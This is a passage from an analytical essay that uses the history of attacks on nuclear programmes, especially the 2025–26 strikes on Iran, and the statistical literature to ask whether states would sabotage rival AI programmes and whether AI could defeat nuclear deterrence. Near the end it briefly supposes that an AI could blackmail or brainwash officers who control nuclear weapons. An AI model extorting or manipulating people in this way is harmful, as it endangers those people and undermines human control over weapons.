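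On 13 June 2025 Israel began twelve days of air strikes. Arms Control Association's *Iran's Nuclear Program After the Strikes* notes that Natanz was the only nuclear target in the first round, and takes the pace and targeting as further evidence that no imminent threat of a bomb drove Israel's decision. The United States joined on 22 June, using its largest conventional bomb for the first time in combat against the enrichment plant inside a mountain at Fordow. It also fired cruise missiles at Natanz and at Isfahan, where Iran stored much of its enriched uranium. Neither attacker presented intelligence that Iran had decided to build a weapon, according to Arms Control Association's *Israel and U.S. Strike Iran's Nuclear Program*.

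If the threat was not imminent, Israel may have attacked when it did because attacking had become less dangerous. In the previous year it had badly weakened Hezbollah, the Lebanese militia that Iran relied on to threaten Israel, and had destroyed many of Iran's air defences. In Bas and Coe's model, by contrast, the attacker waits until its rival is close to success. Israel seems to have acted when k was low, whether or not r was at its highest.

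Trump announced that the strikes had "obliterated" Iran's programme. American officials later said the delay was about two years, while a leaked early assessment by the Defense Intelligence Agency put it at a few months. The best public figures come from a Reuters report of May 2026, carried by Ynet as *Despite war, Iran could still build nuclear weapon within a year*. Before the strikes, American intelligence agencies thought Iran could make a bomb in about three to six months if it decided to. Afterwards they estimated nine months to a year, which means the largest attack yet on a nuclear programme had added roughly six months.

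The strikes had destroyed or badly damaged all three working enrichment plants, but Iran apparently still had its uranium. It had about 440 kilograms enriched to 60 per cent, enough for about ten bombs if enriched further. Ynet's *Five months into US-Israeli strike campaign, Iran's nuclear program remains a threat* (2026) reports an estimate by the Institute for Science and International Security, an American research group, that 265 to 287 kilograms were at Isfahan, up to 80 at Fordow and the rest at Natanz. Most of this uranium was in cylinders about the size of scuba tanks, which people could move without heavy transport if they could reach them.

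On 28 February 2026, eight months after the first strikes, the United States and Israel went to war with Iran again, with the stated aim, among others, of preventing it from getting a nuclear weapon. They killed Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, on the first day. Two months of this much larger war did not change the American estimate of how long Iran would need to build a nuclear weapon. The United States had aimed mainly at Iran's leaders and conventional forces, and few nuclear targets remained that bombs could easily destroy. American officials considered sending troops into the tunnels at Isfahan to take the uranium.

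The estimates may understate the damage. David Albright, who runs the Institute for Science and International Security, told Reuters that the killing of scientists had made it much less certain that an Iranian bomb would work. "Knowledge can't be bombed, but know-how certainly can be destroyed," he said. *Damage to Iran's Nuclear Program*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, also counts the loss of experts among the significant damage and treats rebuilding as a political decision for Iran.

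That decision affects the length of the delay more than the number of ruined buildings does. Nearly eighteen months have passed since the first strikes, longer than the estimate of nine months to a year, and Iran is not known to have a bomb. On 27 October 2026 Rafael Grossi, head of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), told the Security Council that his agency had seen no attempt to repair any of the damaged facilities, according to the Associated Press' *Iran hasn't tried to repair nuclear facilities damaged in US strikes* (2026). Iran may fear another attack, or it may not have decided to build a bomb, which its government has always denied wanting.

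Iran may also be working at sites that were not attacked, which Grossi's statement did not cover. The Belfer Center's policy brief on earlier strikes, *Attacks on Nuclear Infrastructure*, warns that bombing can drive a programme underground and leave the attacker with a false sense of security. Iran has not let Grossi's inspectors return to the sites bombed in June 2025, so they cannot account for the uranium.

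In November 2026 the IAEA also did not know exactly where one of Iran's enrichment plants was, or whether it contained nuclear material, according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026). Iran had declared the new plant, at Isfahan, on 12 June 2025, and the agency planned to inspect it the next day, but the bombing started that day. Israeli and American intelligence may know more, since the strikes of 2025 showed how deeply Israel had penetrated the programme. But the attack deprived the rest of the world of its main source of information, as the raid on Osirak had done in Iraq.

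Iran also retaliated much more widely after the second attack. In June 2025 it fired missiles at Israel and at an American base in Qatar, and the fighting was over in twelve days. In 2026 Iran attacked American allies across the region and blocked the Strait of Hormuz, which normally carries about a fifth of the world's oil. By November the war had cost the United States $48.3 billion in military spending. Republicans lost Congress that month, which Vice President JD Vance attributed to the war's unpopularity.

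Iran's responses probably differed because the attackers' aims had changed. A government that has lost some enrichment plants can hold back to avoid losing more, but it has less reason to if its leader has just been assassinated. The attackers may also have expected Iran to respond as mildly in 2026 as it had in 2025, though the public evidence does not settle this. Retaliation for an attack on AI data centres would likewise depend heavily on whether the victim believed the attacker was only after the data centres.

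An interim deal in June 2026 soon collapsed. In early November, Iran was reportedly considering new proposals on its nuclear programme while Trump threatened a return to full-scale war, according to Al-Monitor's *As Trump weighs Iran strikes, possible nuclear opening emerges* (2026). Andrews and Shawkat (2026) reported in CBS News's *Live Updates* that by 4 December Iran still refused to compromise on its conditions for reopening the strait, and that Trump had said it would "make sense" for Israel to resume its strikes once it had a new government.

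### Do the strong attack and the weak hold back?

The table compares the cases. "Delay" means the extra time before the target could have a bomb, so far as anyone can estimate it.

| Case | Stronger side | What the attacker knew | Retaliation it feared | What it did | Delay gained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| German heavy water, 1942–44 | Neither by much at first | Germany wanted heavy water; not that it had shelved the bomb | Reprisals against Norwegians | Sabotage and bombing | None to a bomb; slowed reactor work |
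| China, 1960–64 | United States | Main sites, but not how close the test was | Land war in Asia | Planned, then held back | None |
| China, 1969 | Soviet Union | China already had a few bombs | Nuclear attack, long land war | Made threats | None |
| Iraq, 1981 | Israel | The reactor, but not Iraq's intentions | Little, with Iraq at war | Air raid | Disputed |
| North Korea, 1994 | United States | The reactor, but not all the plutonium | Destruction of Seoul | Planned a strike, then negotiated | About eight years, by agreement |
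| Syria, 2007 | Israel | The reactor, in detail | Missiles | Air raid, kept secret | Apparently permanent |
| Iran, Stuxnet, to 2010 | United States and Israel | The plant, in detail | Little while it stayed secret | Cyber sabotage | Months to two years |
| Iran, June 2025 | United States and Israel | Main sites; no sign of a decision to build a bomb | Missiles on Israel and American bases | Bombing | About six months |
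| Iran, 2026 | United States and Israel | Less, without inspectors | Missiles, loss of oil supplies | Wider war | None in American estimates by May |

In every peacetime case, a stronger state attacked or considered attacking a weaker newcomer. This fits Burdette and Demelash's ranking, in which the leader is more likely to attack than the follower. But the pattern would look much the same if strength had nothing to do with the motive. Most countries that already had nuclear weapons were powerful and most countries seeking them were not, so nearly any attack on a new programme would have been by a stronger state on a weaker one. Usually, only a strong state can reach such a target. The American government also declassifies many documents, while similar plans by other countries may still be secret.

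If superior strength were enough to explain attacks, there would also have been more of them. The United States was much stronger than Britain and France when they built their bombs, but it did not consider bombing them. Attackers also had to see the target as an enemy. States could plan to stop a programme without good evidence of a weapon. The introduction to Fuhrmann's *Preventive War and the Spread of Nuclear Programs* notes that many of the programmes he studied were officially peaceful and under IAEA safeguards, so AI companies should not expect their civilian purpose to protect them.

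Among enemies, the retaliation an attacker expected best distinguishes the programmes that were attacked from those that were not. Iraq, Syria and Iran were attacked. They had no nuclear weapons, and no major power fought for them, though Hezbollah and other militias took Iran's side in 2026. China and North Korea were not attacked. China had a huge army in 1964 and a few nuclear bombs in 1969, and North Korea could shell Seoul. The attacker's fear of the programme distinguishes the cases much less well. Israel bombed an unfinished reactor in Syria, while the United States left North Korea's plutonium alone. No government in the table bombed a country it knew to have nuclear weapons, as an attacker of either the United States or China would have to do.

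Israel is the closest example of a leader defending a monopoly by force. Most analysts think that it has had nuclear weapons since the late 1960s and is the only country in the Middle East that has them. It attacked rivals' nuclear programmes in 1981, 2007, 2025 and 2026, and carried out sabotage and assassinations in between. The monopoly has lasted, so force can help to preserve one. But the countries it attacked could not destroy Israel in return, and more than forty years after the first attack, Israel is still considering another.

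None of the cases shows a weaker state attacking a stronger state's programme in peacetime. Egypt may have come close in May 1967, when its aircraft flew over Israel's reactor at Dimona and Israeli leaders feared a raid, but Egypt hardly thought of itself as the weaker side. The pattern rests on limited evidence, because weaker states had very few opportunities to make such an attack. The Soviet Union could not have reached American laboratories in 1945. By the time China might have worried about the American and Soviet programmes, both countries had large arsenals that bombing a factory would not have removed.

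Suppose that a frightened follower with the means to attack would do so one time in five. If there had been only two real opportunities since 1945, the chance of seeing no attack would still be 64 per cent. The absence of such attacks is therefore weak evidence about what China would do. China could hit American data centres with missiles or try to sabotage them over a network, and it would have more to fear from an American monopoly on transformative AI than most countries have had to fear from a rival's bomb. Nobody in 1964 expected a nuclear weapon to make its owner permanently superior to every other state, and the State Department could tell the president that it would not change much.

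The exceptions to both patterns occurred in wartime. The Allies attacked Vemork when they feared that Germany was ahead. Iran bombed Osirak in September 1980, about a week after Iraq invaded Iran and months before the Israeli raid. Iraq later bombed Iran's unfinished reactors at Bushehr, and in February 1991 it fired missiles towards Dimona while a far stronger coalition was bombing Iraq. Once two countries are fighting, attacking a research programme adds little risk, and a weak state may try it as readily as a strong one. In 1964, Johnson's advisers ruled out an unprovoked attack on China but kept the option open in case of war. If the United States and China were already fighting over Taiwan, governments' past restraint in peacetime would be a poor guide to whether either would attack the other's data centres.

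## Statistical studies of nuclear monopoly and preventive attack

Statistical studies try to avoid picking cases to suit an argument by collecting every case that fits a definition and comparing those in which states attacked with those in which they did not. Even so, there are very few attacks on nuclear programmes to study.

### When states attack nuclear programmes

Fuhrmann and Kreps (2010), in *Targeting Nuclear Programs in War and Peace*, looked for every case between 1941 and 2000 in which a state struck, or seriously considered striking, the nuclear facilities of a country that had no nuclear weapons. States were more likely to do so if they had already fought the other country, if that country's government was highly autocratic, and if the two countries' foreign policy interests diverged. The prospect of retaliation and the fear of international condemnation did not seem to deter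 them.

The estimated effect of earlier fighting is large but imprecise, with a coefficient of 2.845 and a standard error of 1.006. If this comes from a logistic regression, the usual method for yes-or-no outcomes, earlier violent conflict multiplied the odds of an attack or a serious plan by about 17, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from about 2.4 to more than 120. According to FORRT's *Targeting Nuclear Programs in War and Peace*, an entry in a catalogue of replications, Fox and colleagues got the same figures in 2020 from the original data and code. That makes a calculation error unlikely, but it doesn't test the finding on new cases.

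The finding on retaliation seems to contradict the case histories, in which expected retaliation best distinguished the programmes that states attacked from those they left alone. Much of the difference may come from Fuhrmann and Kreps counting attacks that governments only considered, so that American plans against China and North Korea count alongside Israel's raid on Osirak. If fear of retaliation stops a government after it has drawn up a plan, their measure misses the effect. In his survey of the cases, Fuhrmann attributes American restraint towards both countries partly to the expected military consequences. He also thinks India refrained from bombing Pakistan's enrichment plant at Kahuta in the 1980s partly because its officials feared international condemnation.

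The study also leaves out targets that already had nuclear weapons, so it can't show whether the threat of nuclear retaliation would stop China or the United States from attacking the other.

### Whether unequal power makes an attack more likely

In *Unfair fights*, Schub (2017) argues that a larger initial gap in power raises the probability of preventive conflict, and that shifts near parity are not especially dangerous. The likely attacker is a strong state that expects its advantage to shrink. Many scholars have instead thought war most likely when a rising state is about to draw level with a declining one.

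In *Unfair Fights*, a poster on the same research, Schub explains that a smaller shift in power is enough to make bargaining fail when power is very unequal. A much stronger state can be surer of winning and probably expects to lose less by fighting. The earlier bargaining example shows the same pattern. When the rising state makes the offers, war becomes worthwhile for the declining state if its chance of winning would otherwise fall by at least (1 − p + 0.1c) / 9, where p is its current chance of winning and c is its losses from war. A state with an even chance of winning and losses of 2 would fight to avoid a fall of about 8 percentage points. If it had a 90 per cent chance and losses of only 0.5, a fall of less than 2 points would be enough.

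Schub tested the theory on countries in the early stages of acquiring nuclear capability, and the results support it. But the tests may have the same problem as the case histories, because strong states are also the ones that can reach a distant target. Schub's explanation also depends on the likely losses from a war affecting the decision, and Fuhrmann and Kreps found little sign of that. Both could be right if governments give little weight to those losses when planning attacks and more when deciding whether to carry them out.

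Sobek, Foster and Robison compared countries with nuclear weapons programmes and found that rivals tend to use force before a programme is finished, as Bas and Coe's model of a waiting attacker would predict. The evidence is less clear for countries that have only the capacity to build a bomb. Between 1939 and 2012, 31 countries reached that point and only 10 of them went on to build one. Researchers disagree about whether the capacity alone deters attacks, provokes them or does neither. If AI development has no clear end point, governments may have to react to a rival's general capacity, for which the statistical evidence is least clear.

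### Whether attacks work

*Attacking the Atom* (Kreps and Fuhrmann, 2011) finds that bombing nuclear facilities has slowed proliferation under some conditions. *Military Strikes against Iran's Nuclear Facilities* (Fuhrmann and Kreps, 2012) explains that Israel could stop the Iraqi and Syrian reactor projects because each country had concentrated its facilities in one place. The United States had less success in Iraq in 1991 because it did not know where all the facilities were. Attacks sometimes also frightened off foreign suppliers. France, for example, refused to help Iraq's nuclear programme after the Osirak raid.

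They then applied both studies to Iran, and events have since tested their predictions. They expected an attack to be less likely than the press implied, because neither Israel nor the United States had fought an open war with Iran. They also doubted that an attack would work, because Iran had spread out its facilities, might have secret ones, depended little on foreign suppliers and had enough experts to rebuild.

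The second judgement has held up better, since the strikes of June 2025 seem to have delayed Iran's programme by only about six months. The first looks worse, although Israel and Iran did have a history of open fighting by then, having fired missiles directly at each other in 2024. Two governments attacked a programme that the research had identified thirteen years earlier as a poor target, so evidence that a strike on AI data centres would achieve little might not prevent one.

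### What a nuclear advantage buys

How much a state would risk to keep or prevent a monopoly depends partly on what its owner could use it to demand from others. In January 2013, the journal *International Organization* published two studies with seemingly opposite findings on whether nuclear weapons help a state make such demands.

*Nuclear Superiority and the Balance of Resolve* (Kroenig 2013) treats a crisis between nuclear powers as a contest in which each side runs a growing risk of nuclear war until one gives in. A state with more weapons expects to do better in such a war, so it should hold out longer. Kroenig's data fit this theory, even after he controlled for conventional strength, second-strike forces and the stakes. His later chapter *The Correlates of Nuclear Crisis Outcomes*, which uses a dataset of the same size, estimates that states with nuclear superiority are over ten times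 as likely as their opponents to achieve their basic goals.

In the other study, "Crisis Bargaining and Nuclear Blackmail", Todd Sechser and Matthew Fuhrmann found that when nuclear states used threats to make another country change its behaviour, they succeeded no more often than other states did. They argued that nuclear weapons are bad at seizing what is in dispute and that using them as punishment would badly damage the attacker's own interests, so targets don't believe the threat.

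| | Kroenig | Sechser and Fuhrmann |
|---|---|---|
| Cases | 26 pairs of nuclear-armed states in crises | More than 200 threats, by states with and without nuclear weapons |
| Period | 1946–2001 | 1918–2001 |
| Comparison | The side with more nuclear weapons and the side with fewer | Threats by nuclear states and threats by others |
| Success | Winning the crisis, which may only mean holding firm | Making the other side give in to a demand |

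The two findings can therefore both be true, because a larger arsenal might help a state resist pressure without helping it force concessions from others. The studies also do not always count the same events. Kroenig counts the 1964 Congo crisis as one between the United States and the Soviet Union, although the Americans mainly helped Belgium with a rescue mission and had no direct contact with Soviet forces. Sechser and Fuhrmann use this case to criticize the practice of including everyone that a crisis database lists as a participant.

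Some outcomes also depend on judgement. Kroenig counts the 1969 fighting on the Ussuri River as a Soviet victory. Higgins, Huff and Strezhnev (2013), in *Survivability not Superiority*, object that he relied on Henry Kissinger's memoirs, that most scholars call the fighting a stalemate, and that Chinese troops stayed on the disputed island.

With so few cases, these decisions can change the result. Higgins and colleagues reanalysed Kroenig's data and first corrected an error that made his estimate look too precise. He had entered each pair of states twice, once from each side, so the two entries were not independent: if one side wins, the other does not. His method was supposed to allow for this, but a faulty variable grouped the entries into 17 clusters instead of 26. The original p-value was about 0.003, so a result this strong would be very rare if superiority had no effect. Fixing the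 error raised the p-value to 0.04, and a better correction for small samples raised it to 0.07, just above the usual cut-off of 0.05.

A p-value of 0.07 is still some evidence for Kroenig's claim. But Higgins and colleagues also proposed changes to seven sets of disputed codings. They found that giving these changes even a 5 per cent chance of being right raised the p-value above a looser cut-off of 0.10.

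The most serious problem they raise is that in all but two of the 26 pairs, the side with more nuclear weapons also had stronger conventional forces. The data can therefore hardly show which advantage helped it win, and better coding would not fix this. Higgins and colleagues found a more consistent link between winning and having a secure second strike, though they warn against firm conclusions from such a small dataset. If that link holds, a follower whose nuclear forces could survive an attack would keep much of its bargaining power even if the leader had far better weapons.

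In an H-Diplo/ISSF discussion, Charles Glaser makes a related objection to Kroenig's later book. He thinks Kroenig has not answered the older argument that superiority means little once each side can destroy the other.

*How to Think About Nuclear Crises* (2019) suggests that the findings conflict because crises work in different ways, so the results depend on which crises are sampled. *Threading the Needle* (2025) proposes one such difference. A state can use conventional force to coerce a nuclear-armed opponent if it has both a limited option that works without too much risk of escalation and a strong second strike that discourages the opponent from escalating. The United States and China might both meet these conditions if sabotaging an AI programme proved to be an effective limited option.

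Both sides had nuclear weapons in all of Kroenig's cases, so his study is more relevant to a state with a lead in AI than to one with a monopoly. Sechser and Fuhrmann's data include threats by nuclear states against countries without nuclear weapons, and their result fits the American experience before 1949, when the bomb won few concessions from Stalin.

### Why weaker states confront nuclear powers

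In *Tempting fate*, Avey (2019) asks why states without nuclear weapons confront states that have them. According to Texas National Security Review's *Book Review Roundtable*, his evidence comes from case studies, including the Berlin blockade, China's war with the United States in Korea, Egypt's 1973 attack on Israel and the 1991 Gulf War.

Avey argues that a weaker state can challenge a nuclear power only if its conventional forces are neither too strong nor too weak. War on the Rocks' *Lessons from Conflicts Between Nuclear and Non-Nuclear States* explains the reasoning. If those forces seriously threatened the nuclear power, it might use its nuclear weapons, so the weaker state holds back. If they were hopelessly inferior, the weaker state could not start a fight at all. Between these extremes, the weaker state can mount a challenge because the nuclear power does not need nuclear weapons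 to protect its vital interests.

A follower might likewise sabotage a leader's data centres or seize a disputed island, expecting the leader not to respond with full force. But this depends on the leader's best weapon being too destructive for small disputes. A state with transformative AI might be able to use it at any scale, from causing a brief power cut to disabling an army. Sechser and Fuhrmann's explanation would fail for the same reason, since such weapons might be good at seizing things and have few drawbacks for the state using them. An AI monopoly might therefore extract more from other states, and deter small attacks better, than nuclear weapons have.

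Governments have behaved as though nuclear advantages have value. *Nuclear balance and the initiation of nuclear crises* cites research showing that states have constantly tried to cancel out their rivals' advantages and make their rivals' nuclear forces less survivable. This behavior is relevant to preventive attack because leaders act on what they believe an advantage is worth.

### How little data there is

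Fuhrmann lists more than a dozen attacks on nuclear facilities since 1941, but they are not all independent of one another. Iraq was either the attacker or the target in every attack before 2001 except those on German heavy water. The Iranian and Israeli raids on Osirak are connected, since Israel had proposed to Iran in 1977 that they attack Iraq's facilities together. The American attacks of 1991, 1993 and 1998 were all part of one long conflict with Iraq.

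Peacetime attacks are even rarer. Fuhrmann and Kreps counted only two up to 2012, Israel's raids on Iraq and Syria. Their statistical study includes only the Iraq raid, because the Syria raid falls outside the period it covers.

Researchers can add cases by including attacks that governments planned but abandoned, but only if the plans became known. If historians know of ten attacks and ten abandoned plans, half of all serious plans appear to lead to an attack. If another twenty abandoned plans are still secret, the real share is a quarter. The missing cases are probably not random. The United States has declassified far more than the Soviet Union or China, and its enemies were mostly autocracies, so the link between autocracy and being a target may partly reflect which governments have opened their files.

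Weaker states have also thought about such attacks. Pakistani officials considered striking Indian nuclear installations during a crisis in 1984, when India was the stronger country and had already tested a nuclear device. After the Osirak raid, Libya wanted to attack Israel's reactor at Dimona and asked Iraq and the Soviet Union for help, but neither was interested.

### What the numbers imply for AI

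Schub's result gives some support to Burdette and Demelash, who think an attack to preserve a monopoly is more likely than an attack to prevent one. The United States and China are closer to equal now than they would be if one of them had turned a monopoly into military power. An attack to preserve the monopoly would then come when the gap in power was larger, which is when Schub expects preventive conflict. This argument would not apply if the monopoly had not yet made the leader much stronger.

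Fuhrmann and Kreps's findings are more useful for predicting which country would attack than whether the attacker would be ahead. China is an autocracy whose interests diverge from those of the United States, and the two fought in Korea, though more than seventy years ago. Based on these variables, an American attack on a Chinese programme looks more likely than the reverse, even if China were ahead and the attack were meant to deny it a monopoly. But Chinese leaders may be as wary of American democracy as Americans are of Chinese autocracy.

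The dispute over nuclear superiority hardly affects the ranking. If a technological advantage brings large concessions, it gives the leader more to protect and the follower more to fear.

Like the case histories, the data include no peacetime attack meant to stop another state from becoming the world's only nuclear power, so the studies cannot compare that kind of attack with attacks on newcomers.

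Suppose the record is 1.5 times as likely if leaders are readier to attack than followers as it is if followers are readier. Someone who started at 50 per cent should then be 60 per cent confident that leaders are readier. The 1.5 ratio is a guess, and the discovery of a serious Soviet plan from the 1940s to attack the American nuclear programme could reverse the conclusion.

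## What a monopoly would give its holder, and for how long

The bargaining examples used invented figures, in which a follower's chance of winning a war fell from 0.5 to 0.1 once the leader had finished its system. A real government's reasons to attack would depend on how much stronger transformative AI made its owner and how long the owner stayed ahead. Between countries with nuclear weapons, the size of that advantage depends largely on whether AI could stop the victim of an attack from retaliating.

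### The case for a decisive advantage

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) distinguishes two levels of superiority. With "subnuclear dominance", a state could subdue its adversaries even though their nuclear deterrents still worked, perhaps by using advanced drones or a cyberweapon that could suddenly destroy a country's critical infrastructure. A "strategic monopoly" would also neutralize those deterrents, leaving rivals at the leader's mercy. The paper compares a state that alone had superintelligence to the Conquistadors facing the Aztecs, because superintelligence would speed up all later military invention.

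More recently, Leopold Aschenbrenner wrote on his website, Situational Awareness, that a lead of one to three years in superintelligence could be as decisive as the American-led coalition's advantage over Iraq in the Gulf War. Iraq had no nuclear weapons, so this comparison fits subnuclear dominance better than a strategic monopoly. But *Nuclear Deterrence in the Age of AGI* (Goldstein and Salib, 2025) reports that Aschenbrenner also thinks a superintelligence could use sensors to find an enemy's nuclear weapons and billions of tiny drones to disable them.

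In an interview with 80,000 Hours, Sam Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani, who wrote about AI and nuclear deterrence for *Foreign Affairs*, described the main ways a state could use AI to overcome a rival's nuclear deterrent. It could destroy all the rival's nuclear weapons at once, which strategists call a splendid first strike. It could disable the networks that carry the order to retaliate. Or it could build missile defences good enough to stop whatever the rival launched.

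AI could plausibly help with each of these. Missile submarines are the hardest weapons to find, because radar barely penetrates seawater and modern submarines are very quiet. Machine learning might detect one by combining faint evidence from sonar, the hull's effect on the magnetic field, and satellite radar images of its wake. Russia and China also keep missiles on trucks, which hide in tunnels and under bridges. The United States probably collects more images and intercepted signals than its analysts can examine. If software could use them to narrow the search for the trucks, the United States would have a smaller area to bomb.

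Pimpale (2026), in *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence*, argues that cost, more than physics, has kept a disarming strike out of reach. If a missile costs $1 million and the interceptor that stops it costs $10 million, the defender has to spend far more than the attacker. If AI did most of the leader's engineering and paperwork, and an interceptor cost $100,000, building more interceptors would be worthwhile. Pimpale thinks AI could make military hardware about ten times cheaper to develop and build by the mid-2030s. The leader could then afford radar and laser satellites to detect submarines, underwater drones to follow them, and tens of thousands of interceptors in orbit. More accurate missiles could also carry smaller warheads. Pimpale estimates that a disarming strike might then kill tens of thousands of people instead of millions, which could make leaders less reluctant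 to order one.

The evidence for the tenfold saving comes partly from the accounts of two rocket companies. Research and development takes 28 to 48 per cent of their spending, and administration and sales another 21 or 22 per cent. Even if AI eliminated both, their costs would fall by only about half to two-thirds. To reach a tenfold saving, they would also have to cut production costs by about two-thirds to four-fifths. Some of those production costs are for suppliers' engineering and testing. Pimpale gives the example of the star tracker, a device that measures which way a satellite is facing, which can cost over $100,000 but may contain only a few thousand dollars' worth of parts. A large saving is therefore believable, but a tenfold one would require lower costs in manufacturing and at suppliers as well as in design.

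Faster growth is another possible source of power. An economy in which AI did most of the work might outgrow the rest of the world, and Delaney lists this as one route to a decisive strategic advantage. In TIME's *The Nuclear-Level Risk of Superintelligent AI*, Hendrycks and his co-authors add that an intelligence explosion could keep widening the first country's lead.

### Why a nuclear deterrent might survive

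James Fearon, whose 1995 article underlies much of the bargaining theory, doubts that AI, even superintelligence, would give anyone a decisive advantage over a nuclear power. In his chapter on nuclear weapons in the volume by Kreps and colleagues, he argues that these weapons changed international politics because a country can use them to destroy an enemy's cities without first defeating its army. To reverse that, AI would have to make possible either a disarming strike or a nearly perfect defence.

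A disarming strike would have to destroy submarines, mobile launchers, bombers and hidden stores of weapons at once. Thousands of steps involving sensors, missiles and people would have to go right, and nobody could rehearse the whole operation. Fearon therefore thinks even a superintelligence could not reliably estimate the chance of success. It could run simulations, but it would have no real cases to check them against.

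Suppose a strike had 1,000 steps that all had to work, each independent of the others and without a backup. If each step had a 99.9 per cent chance of working, the strike would succeed about 37 per cent of the time. At 99.99 per cent, it would succeed about 90 per cent of the time, leaving a one in ten chance of nuclear retaliation. Planners would improve these odds by aiming several weapons at each target, but backups would not help against a mistake that affected everything at once, such as a decoy that fooled every sensor.

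Edward Geist, a RAND researcher, goes further in his book *Deterrence Under Uncertainty* (2023). By Fearon's account, Geist argues that no computer, perhaps not even a quantum one, could combine the sensor data well enough to find every weapon, because the calculation may be intractable. The defender can make it harder by adding decoys. Winter-Levy is not sure he would go that far. A problem can be intractable in general but easy in a particular case, and the attacker has only one case to solve. But the defender decides where and how to hide, and will try to make that case hard.

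Geist also thinks AI may help deception more than detection. Perry World House's *Exploring the Implications of Military Artificial Intelligence for Deterrence* summarises his idea that AI could act as a "fog of war machine", allowing deterrence to hold. Hendrycks and colleagues list the same machine among their possible superweapons, since AI-generated deceptions could also mask an attacker's intentions. Both uses seem possible, but confusion should help a country that needs to hide a few weapons more than one trying to find them all.

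A cyberattack might replace some of the missiles in a first strike, but Fearon expects the damage to command networks to be temporary. The attacker would still have to destroy the weapons or overthrow the government before the victim recovered. Nuclear states already keep much of their equipment off outside networks, and could isolate it more strictly. Cutting off the leadership might not prevent retaliation. As Lalwani told 80,000 Hours, British submarine commanders carry a letter from the prime minister, which they open if they conclude that a nuclear strike has destroyed the country. The Soviet Union built a system called Perimeter to trigger retaliation automatically if its leaders were dead.

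Fearon thinks missile defence would be even harder. The retaliating country could add decoys, use missiles that change course unpredictably, or deliver its warheads by other means. Russia has been developing Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo, apparently in part because it worries about American missile defences. A frightened country could also smuggle small nuclear devices into its enemy's territory. According to Winter-Levy, the United States is discussing a system that would cost about $3.5 trillion over 20 years and might stop North Korea's long-range missiles, but not Russia's. If everything became ten times cheaper, the same money would buy far more interceptors, but Russia could still use its torpedoes.

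If a follower keeps a secure second strike, a richer leader still cannot safely invade it. According to Winter-Levy, the United States and South Korea have about 1,000 times North Korea's combined economic output, but they have little ability to coerce it. Fearon compares wars before nuclear weapons to wrestling matches, which depend on strength and skill. He compares crises between nuclear powers to auctions in risk, which are much like Kroenig's contests. The weaker side can win if it cares more about the outcome, and few things matter more to a government than its own survival.

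A follower would have less protection in disputes that mattered less to it. Goldstein and Salib point out that nuclear powers do not usually threaten nuclear war over proxy wars, so a country with AGI might start and win many of them. They argue that if the United States lost the AI race, it could no longer police the world but could still defend its own territory. Fearon accepts that AI could help a state seize marginal territory, and thinks China might use it to disable American forces at the start of an attack on Taiwan. The ability to win conflicts short of nuclear war could therefore be worth a great deal. A government might sabotage a rival's AI programme to avoid losing Taiwan or its alliances, even if it would not start a nuclear war over them.

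### Where Fearon's argument is weakest

Many of Fearon's countermeasures would take time, and a war could start before they were ready. Like Mueller, Fearon expects the leader to face delays too. According to Winter-Levy, the outcome depends on whether AI turns into military advantage faster than the threatened states adapt. In a partial precedent, the US Navy became good at tracking Soviet submarines between the 1960s and the 1980s, because they were relatively noisy and had to pass through narrow waters to reach the open ocean. The Soviet Union was slow to respond, though the Americans never tracked its submarines well enough for a splendid first strike.

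Winter-Levy cites an analysis by Tom Stefanick, who expects missile submarines to remain reliable for at least the next 20 years. If AI made research on detecting submarines ten times faster, 20 years of work would take two, and a navy could hardly replace its submarines in that time. The leader would still have to deploy its new sensors in orbit or at sea, where others could notice them.

| What the leader would gain | What it would need | Warning to its rivals | Possible answers |
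|---|---|---|---|
| Finding mobile launchers in existing data | Mostly software | Perhaps none | Netting, decoys, moving faster |
| Disabling command networks | Software and secret access | None unless the rival finds the intrusion | Isolated networks, standing orders to retaliate |
| Tracking submarines | Many satellites, sensors and underwater drones | Visible construction | Jamming, decoys, protected waters |
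| Stopping missiles | Thousands of interceptors | Years of visible construction | More missiles, decoys, torpedoes |

The possibilities at the top of the table could arrive suddenly. Other states might not know that American computers had become much better at analysing data the United States already had, and so might not realise they needed to adapt. But the whole strike would be ready only when the slowest part of the plan was. A leader that had found only the mobile launchers would still face the submarines, each of which can carry as many as 200 warheads.

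Pimpale raises a different difficulty. The follower might adapt in time and still lose, because if AI made everything cheaper for the leader alone, each new silo could cost the follower more than it cost the leader to counter it. This is a serious objection to countermeasures such as silos and submarines, but a weaker one to fake trucks and nets over roads, which the follower can afford without advanced AI.

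Fearon also asks whether an attacker could be confident of destroying everything, which is a demanding standard for success. American policy has long also aimed at "damage limitation", destroying as many enemy weapons as possible so that fewer hit American cities. Many academics consider this pointless because even a tenth of Russia's or China's arsenal would devastate the United States. Supporters reply that losing two cities is very different from losing twenty. A president who agreed with them would need less from AI than Fearon assumes, especially if the alternative seemed to be a larger war later.

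Fear during a crisis could be more dangerous than a planned strike. Fearon thinks few leaders would attempt a first strike in cold blood, but he worries about a confrontation in which each side suspects that the other is about to strike. The follower could panic if the leader merely seemed likely to believe that its new capability worked, even if it didn't. The follower might also take precautions that would make accidents more likely, such as letting junior commanders launch weapons or driving its missile trucks faster. AI could therefore raise the risk of nuclear war even if it never made a nuclear war winnable.

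Fearon leaves some capabilities out of his discussion. He compares arguments about superintelligence to Calvinball, a game in the comic strip *Calvin and Hobbes* whose players make up the rules as they go along. He argues that if people may assume an AI can do anything physics allows, the only rational policy is to destroy AI work everywhere, since nobody could trust even their own government with such power. He also says he is not sure what anyone could do about an AI that could brainwash or extort the people who control nuclear weapons.

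It is reasonable to set such cases aside when choosing a policy, but they remain possible. Brainwashing may be far-fetched, but blackmail is plausible, and an AI could make it much easier to find officers with something to hide. Fearon also does not know whether one side's AI could clear intruders from that side's networks while disabling the other side's military communications. If it could, the leading side might win conventional battles very easily, at least at first.

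Informed people therefore reach very different conclusions, as Delaney and his sceptical reader did. Goldstein and Salib are unsure whether AGI could defeat a nuclear deterrent. Fearon thinks it unlikely, but Pimpale thinks it could happen by the mid-2030s. Some of this disagreement is about timing. Fearon's argument is most convincing for the first months of a monopoly, when the leader would have new designs but few new weapons. Pimpale's argument would be more convincing if the monopoly lasted ten years and the follower could not keep up.

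Even a follower that expected the worst might hesitate to attack. Winter-Levy observes that governments know what nuclear war looks like, but can only guess what life would be like if a rival won the AI race.

### When an early lead would last

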